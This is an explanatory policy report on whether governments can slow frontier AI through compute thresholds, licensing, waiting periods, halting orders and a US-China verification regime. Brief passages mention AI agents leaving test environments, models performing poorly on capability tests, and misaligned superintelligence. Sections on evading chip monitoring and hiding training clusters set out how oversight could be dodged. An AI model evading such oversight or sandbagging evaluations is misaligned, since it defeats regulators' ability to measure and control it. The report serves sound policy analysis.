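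However, small models cannot learn everything a larger model can do. R1 scored 71.5% on a hard multiple-choice science test. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so it is much better for catching up with the best models than for overtaking them. In a halt that left existing services running, people could keep copying today's best abilities into cheaper models, but they would need other methods to go further. Companies could make copying harder by offering their strongest models only to selected customers.

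### Training across many sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange data after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests, this cut communication 500-fold. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

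In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods. Controls become easier to evade as the compute requirement falls. If officials monitored every cluster of more than 16 H100s, someone who wanted to train with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 1,800 unmonitored clusters, even if no time were lost to slow connections. Training with 10^24 FLOP would take only about 18, which would be far easier to keep secret.

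Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, have internet providers look for telltale data transfers, or ask intelligence agencies to find the operators. Limiting memory would help because in the basic method each site has to hold a full copy of the model. But skilled operators might disguise the traffic, and lowering the permitted cluster size would mean inspecting many more harmless owners.

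### Computation after pretraining

Developers increasingly improve models after pretraining. Some of this is reinforcement learning, which still counts as training compute if the law is well written. But a model can also do better by reasoning for longer each time someone uses it, and that computation does not count towards a training threshold.

Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which combined both approaches, improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Running models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 says that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

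AISI's hacking tests suggest that a weak model often cannot make up for its weakness by working longer. A long attempt cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the simulated attack. If dangerous results require a vast amount of computation during use, only large data centres can supply it, and Barnett points out that a halt would already cover those. If they require little, officials would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it.

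### Lowering the threshold

Governments can respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval for those above 10^22, and allowing clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the proposal starts with a reasonable margin.

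That margin would shrink if research continued. If the compute needed for the same capabilities fell tenfold each year, the ban's threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 within two years to keep them out of reach. The ban would then cover training runs that the original proposal allows with approval and monitoring, including some that universities and small companies could afford. Lowering the threshold also wouldn't stop training on chips that inspectors cannot find. MIRI's researchers fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to reach these capabilities, and they do not want governments to monitor those computers.

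### Could governments restrict the research itself?

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a rule like this.

The best argument that a ban could work is that few people do this research. MIRI's researchers estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. If a government recruited many of the best for a secret project, it might struggle to hide that they had left public work.

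Developing better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with relatively few chips, use much more for experiments than for final training runs. Monitoring large clusters would therefore slow this research as well as training. A halt would help even if it only slowed the research. If it reduced the yearly fall in required compute from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, the wait in the first example would grow from 2 years to 4.2.

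But it is hard to stop ideas from spreading. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers could move to a country that refused inspections, and governments might keep inspectors out of military laboratories. A rule aimed at people would also be much less effective if AI systems did the research themselves. Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent gain came from better training data, which a ban on algorithms alone would not cover. A ban that included data could affect anyone who prepares high-quality text or practice problems for a model.

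The harm to science could be large, because methods for training a chatbot efficiently also help people who build models for medicine or weather forecasting. MIRI's researchers would exempt safe, specialised systems. But an official would have to decide whether a new technique was specialised enough, often before anyone knew what it was good for, and scientists might avoid whole subjects to stay out of trouble.

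American courts might also object to restrictions on publishing research. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Restrictions on a few large companies would be easier to defend and less harmful than restrictions on universities, since those companies already keep many of their methods secret. Restricting only those companies would also cover less of the research.

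### When would a halt become unenforceable?

The same formula gives rough dates for smaller amounts of hidden hardware. The table assumes that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today is just capable enough to be dangerous and that research continues at its present pace.

| Hidden hardware | Compute it can supply | Date if the requirement falls 3 times a year | Date if it falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
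| 290 H100s for 100 days | 10^24 FLOP | Early 2031 | Late 2028 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Mid-2032 | Mid-2029 |
| One H100 for a year | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Early 2035 | Late 2030 |

The last row is the least reliable because a single chip has too little memory to train a large model in the usual way, and efficiency may improve more slowly at small scales. The starting point is also uncertain. If a dangerous model would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, every date is about two years later in the slower case and one year later in the faster case. If 10^25 FLOP is enough, the dates are earlier by the same amounts.

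The claim that a halt will be unenforceable by 2030 is therefore plausible for capabilities close to today's, but only if the compute requirement keeps falling at about the rate of Epoch AI's best guess. At the older estimate, governments would have until the early 2030s. For much more capable models, chip controls should last longer in either case, provided that governments have found most of the large clusters. A halt that began soon and slowed research would make all these dates later.

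If a dangerous model's weights were published or stolen, compute controls could lose their hold in a single day, because a finished model needs only a few chips to run. Barnett adds that nobody can reliably prove that a company has deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. He expects no clear warning before it is too late, and argues that governments should start tracking chips now, while training a dangerous model still takes a large cluster.

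## Could licences, waiting periods and halting orders slow frontier development?

Governments can also regulate AI companies directly instead of counting their chips. Under a licensing rule, nobody may train, use or release a model without a regulator's permission. A halting order is a binding government order to stop training, using or releasing a particular model. Governments could also require waiting periods like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day one. In early December 2026, American lawmakers published two bills that would use some of these tools, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress for a law that includes most of them.

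### One model's path through a licensing system

Suppose an American company plans to start training a new frontier model in January 2028. The table compares what would happen under a licensing system that covers every stage with what would happen under a law that covers only release.

| Stage | Full licensing | Law that covers only release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company reports the planned run, its size and its security measures | No report |
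| Training | The regulator permits the run and requires tests at set points | The company trains as it likes |
| Internal deployment | Evaluators test the model before staff use it for AI research | Staff can use it at once |
| Decision on release | The regulator approves, sets conditions or refuses | The same |
| Appeal | The company can ask a court to overturn the decision | The same, but the company keeps using the model internally |
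| Monitoring | The company reports incidents, and evaluators retest the model after big updates | Only for versions on sale |
| Withdrawal | The regulator can order the company to switch the model off | The company stops selling it but can keep using it |

Under the weaker law, a company that finishes training a model in March and is refused permission to release it in June has already had three months of the model's help in building a successor, and can keep using it for that. The refusal protects the public from misuse by customers but hardly affects recursive self-improvement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

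The decision is the hardest stage to design. A regulator should say in advance which test results would justify a refusal, but nobody has a reliable way to turn test results into a probability of disaster. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process can require officials to explain their decisions and listen to the company, but it can't establish how dangerous the model is.

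Appeals are also difficult. If a company can sell its model until a court rules, it gains by dragging out the case. If it can't, a mistaken refusal could outlast the few months when a frontier model is most valuable. Open-weight models need a final decision before publication, because the company cannot withdraw them afterwards.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals with a similar structure. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

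| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Status | House discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Senate bill, 3 December 2026 | Revision of a House bill from July 2026 |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
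| What a developer needs | Tests before internal or external deployment; models must meet government standards | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government | The government |
| Limits on capability growth | The regulator can require them | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

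The MONITOR Act is the closest to an ordinary licence. It would turn the Trump administration's informal control over releases into a formal approval requirement, but because that approval applies to release, much of the gap for internal deployment would remain.

The SAFE AI Act, which also covers internal deployment, would address the pace of development more directly than any earlier bill. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests models by agreement, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

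The SAFE draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers. Victims would no longer have to rely entirely on general law, the way California is in its suit over the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Liability adds little deterrence against a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway, so the bill also needs to include a power to block models.

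All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a big change from September, when Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would have let Washington block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Eighteen months is a long time

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, companies would not have to meet the new standards until January 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to automate AI research in 2027. If that forecast is right, most measures other than the emergency power would not yet be in force when they were most needed.

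Officials need some of this time to hire people, write standards and hear objections. But Congress could make the simpler duties take effect sooner. For example, a company can report a planned training run before officials have decided how to judge the finished model. The original FRONTIER bill gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

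None of these proposals is close to becoming law, and sponsors will have to introduce or reintroduce their bills in the new Congress in January. Democrats will control it, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Maloy's support therefore matters more than one vote normally would. The original FRONTIER bill had more Republican support. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists Republicans among the bill's sponsors and says it went from discussion draft to bill in only seven weeks. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

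### What Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for

Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. As Parekh summarises them, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents;
2. government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training or use;
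3. embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's, check whether its safety measures work as it says;
4. a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait;
5. the government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

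Together, these proposals go further than the SAFE draft on self-improvement, because the draft would let a regulator limit its speed, while Amodei would write a limit into the law.

In the same week as the new bills, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Standards with that goal could range from voluntary audits to strict licensing. OpenAI's position on licences has changed before. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the company advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's support for standards will be easier to judge when it takes a position on a particular bill.

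### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A 90-day wait doesn't stop research for 90 days. The company can keep working with its older models, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it. The following example assumes that:

- each new model would take six months to develop at the company's present speed;
- once the company can use a new model for research, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast as with the previous model;
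- every new model triggers the wait.

The first model takes six months to develop with or without a waiting period. Without one, the second takes four months because the company can use the first to help develop it. With a 90-day wait, the second takes five months. The company does half the work in three months at its old speed, then the other half in two months with the first model's help.

| Model | Finished, with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait | Delay from the 90-day wait |
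|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6.0 | Month 6.0 | Month 6.0 | None |
| 2 | Month 10.0 | Month 10.7 | Month 11.0 | 1.0 month |
| 3 | Month 12.7 | Month 14.0 | Month 14.7 | 2.0 months |
| 4 | Month 14.4 | Month 16.4 | Month 17.3 | 2.9 months |
| 5 | Month 15.6 | Month 18.2 | Month 19.2 | 3.6 months |
| 6 | Month 16.4 | Month 19.5 | Month 20.8 | 4.4 months |

The delay is much shorter than the 15 months that five full stops of 90 days would cause. It depends heavily on how much each model speeds up progress. If each model made progress only 1.2 times as fast, the total delay would be about two and a half months. Under the original assumptions, a 180-day wait for each model would delay development by about seven months in total.

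Lifland gets similar results from a more detailed model, in which a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A real law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many small updates and argue that none was significant.

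The wait would limit development more as AI research speeds up. If a model can't help build another until 90 days after it is finished, AI can improve AI at most about four times a year, however fast the models work. Evaluators would also have three months to study each model before it helped build the next.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed wait would probably add less than half a year. The rest would have to come from the blocking power in his fifth principle, and how much time that adds depends on how demanding the government's standards are.

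Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a cap on the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an auditor would check the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid burst of AI self-improvement by a year. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers could then use existing models more while new ones arrived more slowly. The SAFE draft's wording on inputs to development looks broad enough to allow such a cap.

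### When should a government be able to order a halt?

A halting order is the quickest of these tools, and several American proposals include one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The original FRONTIER bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend both the development and use of a model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

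Officials can typically use these powers only when a catastrophe is "imminent" or a danger is "immediate". That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but officials may not recognise the danger in time. A draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers in the autumn had a particularly high threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that California's SB 53 covers (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so officials might not have been able to use this power even during the attack.

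Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law also has to specify what evidence justifies an order and who can give it, and that someone should test the shutdown procedure in advance. Testing would be useful because a company that has never switched off all copies of a model may not know which of its own systems would fail without it.

Nuclear power offers a better model for what should trigger a halting order. In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered five of them to shut down after engineers found an error in a computer program used to calculate how earthquakes would strain the pipes. None of those plants had had an accident. The NRC did not have to prove that disaster was imminent, because the operators could no longer show that their plants met an existing standard. An AI regulator could act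 on the same basis if the law required developers to show, for example, that they could detect an agent leaving its test environment. This is a reason for the SAFE draft's safety standards to take effect much sooner after its emergency power does.

### Can a law define self-improvement?

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that anyone can pause recursive self-improvement without first defining it. It is unclear whether the term covers a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that also runs experiments and chooses the best results. AI companies already do much of this every day, so a broad ban would stop ordinary engineering, and a narrow one might have no effect.

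Amodei proposes the waiting period partly because he accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum. A regulator would not have to decide how much automation counts as self-improvement, but it would have to know when a company finished a model, whether that model was significantly more capable than the last, and what staff used it for during the wait. How staff used the model is the hardest to check, because Amodei's rule would allow safety research during the wait, and a better method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more capable. Embedded evaluators could read the company's records and question its staff, but they would still have to make some hard judgements.

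A cap on compute avoids most of these definitions, but someone still has to classify each experiment as capabilities research or something else. A limit on growth in capabilities avoids that classification but depends on tests that measure capabilities well. Companies would also have a reason to make their models perform poorly on those tests.

Congress could start by measuring how far AI systems autonomously develop later models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would not slow development by itself, but officials would need the information to set a sensible limit. Lorica finds some rules more practical than a ban, such as requiring a company to evaluate a model before using it to develop the next. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because customers'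 use may never reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's own research tools.

### Would licences protect the companies that already lead?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. A costly licence can favour established companies, which can afford the lawyers and tests that a new competitor may not be able to pay for. The nuclear start-up NuScale said it spent over $500 million preparing its first reactor design for approval by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

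Rules that apply only to the developers that spend the most reduce this problem, because a company spending billions of dollars on chips can afford a serious evaluation. The original FRONTIER bill had such tiers and required only "very large" developers to get an outside judgement of whether their safety practices were adequate. A start-up could still suddenly become subject to the requirements if it found a cheap way to build a frontier model. The government could pay for the testing in such cases, since the public benefits from it too.

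Anthropic's draft bill shows another form of capture, in which leading companies help write weak rules. The draft set a high bar for blocking a model, and would have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER bill and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Amodei's November principles are considerably tougher and would let states go beyond federal law.

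Sacks is right that companies try to shape the rules in their own interest. But Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's change of mind about licensing suggest that leading companies often want lighter rules. That is hard to explain if they see strict licences mainly as protection from competitors. Lawmakers can treat a company's draft as evidence of what it wants and still write a stricter law.

### Who would do the testing?

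How well licensing works depends on the people who examine the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, says that the framework's release requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If a handful of officials have to examine several frontier models at once, they can either approve models they don't understand or delay them all. The commentary notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators from scratch.

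Lorica expects governments to struggle to hire enough experts and is interested in private testers, but warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. Manufacturers pay it too, but insurers relied on its early tests and lost money when products caught fire, which gave it a reason to be strict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, which would weaken their link to developers.

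Even an experienced regulator can approve an unsafe product, as happened in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. The agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software and that the FAA had overseen the company poorly. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

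Yet the aviation licensing system as a whole has a good record. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person, although airlines carried hundreds of millions of passengers a year. Accident investigations and better training account for much of this record. The comparison also makes AI licensing look more promising than it is, because engineers understand why aeroplanes fly far better than anyone understands why a model behaves as it does.

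The NRC has useful answers to the problems of staffing and independence. It charges companies for most of the cost of regulating them, so it does not depend only on general taxes. It also stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them after several years so that they don't get too close to the staff. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks, but the nuclear inspectors may be a better precedent for the SAFE draft because they work for a regulator that can shut the plant.

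### Would developers move abroad?

A company might respond to a strict licence by training its models in another country. Moving a frontier developer is much harder than moving a headquarters, because the company would need thousands of employees willing to go and large data centres with enough electricity, which take years to build. The United States could also use export law to deny it advanced chips. Congress could require a licence for any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, so a company that wanted American customers would still need one after moving. A country with plenty of electricity and money might still attract some research, especially if the licence was much stricter than other countries' rules.

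Existing foreign companies are a bigger concern than American companies that move abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably partly true, since companies that follow a leader benefit from its discoveries. But a Chinese developer only months behind could continue with its own research, so the effect would shrink as the American lead disappeared.

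### Is the delay worth what people lose?

Delaying AI could delay medicines and other benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a 90-day waiting period delayed this benefit by 4.4 months, about 2.2 million more people would die.

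That would be a terrible loss of life if the wait achieved nothing. But with more than eight billion people alive, the wait would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.03 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 3,700. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, this means removing a little under 0.3% of the danger, while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero should reject the wait. The calculation counts only deaths among people alive today. It probably overstates how many deaths the wait would cause, because new medicines also need laboratory work and clinical trials that a faster model could not shorten much.

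A temporary delay does more harm if it becomes permanent. The NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak growth in electricity demand were major reasons, so licensing alone was not to blame. But power companies burned coal and gas instead, and pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if the law required it to consider only the harm a model might cause. Congress could guard against this by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring the regulator to explain what evidence would change a refusal. Congress could also exempt current models and specialised medical systems from licensing.

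## Could the United States and China agree on a slowdown and check that it is kept?

American licences cannot slow a developer in China, so a slowdown that lasts longer than America's lead would probably need an agreement with Beijing. In 2026 the two governments promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has offered to limit how fast its own developers advance.

### Three summits in one year

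The two governments last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another round. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the two countries to continue practical cooperation on safety while they compete.

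Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first concrete step came with Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, when both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

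They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase could cover anything from the incident channel to a limit on training. On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over chips and export controls.

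Each government has suspected that calls for restraint were a trick to help the other. In September, Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. China's leaders and state-backed media said Amodei was spreading fear to benefit America. Both governments have since softened. Xi has publicly proposed guarding together against misuse of AI, which is a different danger from losing control of it. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which is close to Xi's own language. A joint rule against AI research without human supervision would be a natural next step.

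The incident channel could stop a crisis from getting worse, but it is useful only after something has gone wrong. Without it, if American AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a military attack.

### What a halt agreement would contain

The most detailed public proposal for going further is the halt agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The table lists its parts.

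| Part | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 | Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs |
| Chips | Clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities | Governments must first find the chips already sold |
| Use of chips | Inspectors check that chips run existing models or do permitted training | Inspectors need constant physical access until better devices exist |
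| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Officials have to monitor scientists |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project | Strong measures could start a conflict |
| Exit | Restrictions end when alignment methods have worked for years and experts agree on them | This could take decades |

The training limit is so strict that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, though people could keep using existing copies. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, calls its own thresholds guesses and suggests that a real treaty might leave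 such numbers out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. The researchers therefore want the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, rewarding those that join with access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning those that refuse.

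They acknowledge that under such an agreement people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They propose to reach an agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The new incident channel would fit well in that first stage.

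Another concession is that a country that openly quit could start training at once, because the agreement lets chips keep running existing models. A million H100s working together could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, or 10^27 in a month. Other governments would know immediately but have very little time to respond. Destroying the chips would remove this danger, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade, but everyone would lose the AI services they use now.

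Self-interest gives the United States and China one reason to accept a slowdown. Scher points out in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owners too.

### How each side could check on the other

Verification has to cover where the chips are, what they are being used for and whether anyone is working in secret. No single method covers all three.

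| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large new data centres | What the chips are doing; small sites; chips inside old factories | Yes, for large sites |
| Chip records | Gaps between the number of chips made and the number declared | Chips sold before good records began | Partly |
| Inspections | The number and type of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Technically yes, but no AI agreement provides for them |
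| Monitors on chips and network cables | Forbidden training at a declared site | Chips without monitors; successful tampering | Only as prototypes and designs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret teams and forbidden research | Loyal or frightened staff | Yes in open societies, poorly in closed ones |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, orders and plans | Well-guarded small projects | Yes, but unevenly |

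Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need substations and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already estimates how much power the biggest American sites use from satellite images and building permits. But a government could install chips in a factory that already draws a lot of electricity, and satellite images would show little change.

Chip records are most useful for new chips, since so few factories make them. Past sales are hard to trace, and estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that China could leave tens of thousands of chips out of its first declaration without anyone being able to prove it. American export controls reduce the number of chips in China that inspectors would have to find, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, whose records the United States cannot see.

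Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to tell training apart from ordinary use. One way is to limit how fast data can leave each server. Suppose a server with eight chips answers customers at 10,000 tokens a second, which at about four bytes a token is 40 kilobytes a second. Servers training a trillion-weight model together have to exchange updates of about two terabytes, and a single update would take 19 months at that rate. A device on the cable that enforced the limit could therefore block joint training with little effect on customers. In practice the limit would have to be looser, because the largest models run on several servers.

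Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks just like serving customers and produces little more than text. To tell the two apart, inspectors would also have to know where the model's answers go.

They could also check samples of the chips' work. A monitor would record some of the inputs and outputs of randomly chosen chips, and inspectors would repeat the calculation on a sealed computer, using the model that the company had declared. If the results differed, the chip had been doing something else. If 5% of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were secretly training a model, checking 90 would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. That assumes the operator can't forge the records or predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

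In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually verify an agreement by combining six largely independent methods, some built into chips, some attached to them and some based on personnel. But they warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested some of the technology. Each country would also have to trust that the monitoring devices were not being used to spy on it. Engineers from both sides could build the monitors together, then take some apart at random before installing the rest.

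Intrusive inspection between rivals has worked before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But counting large objects is much easier than determining what a chip has calculated.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries and argues that verification could let them work together on more of the risks they share. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sketches how, after a warning shot, the two governments might combine verification methods that need the other side's consent with methods that don't.

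### How large a secret project could stay hidden?

A rough estimate is possible with the same assumptions about chips that gave 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Compute in a year | Likelihood of staying hidden for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | High |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Moderate |
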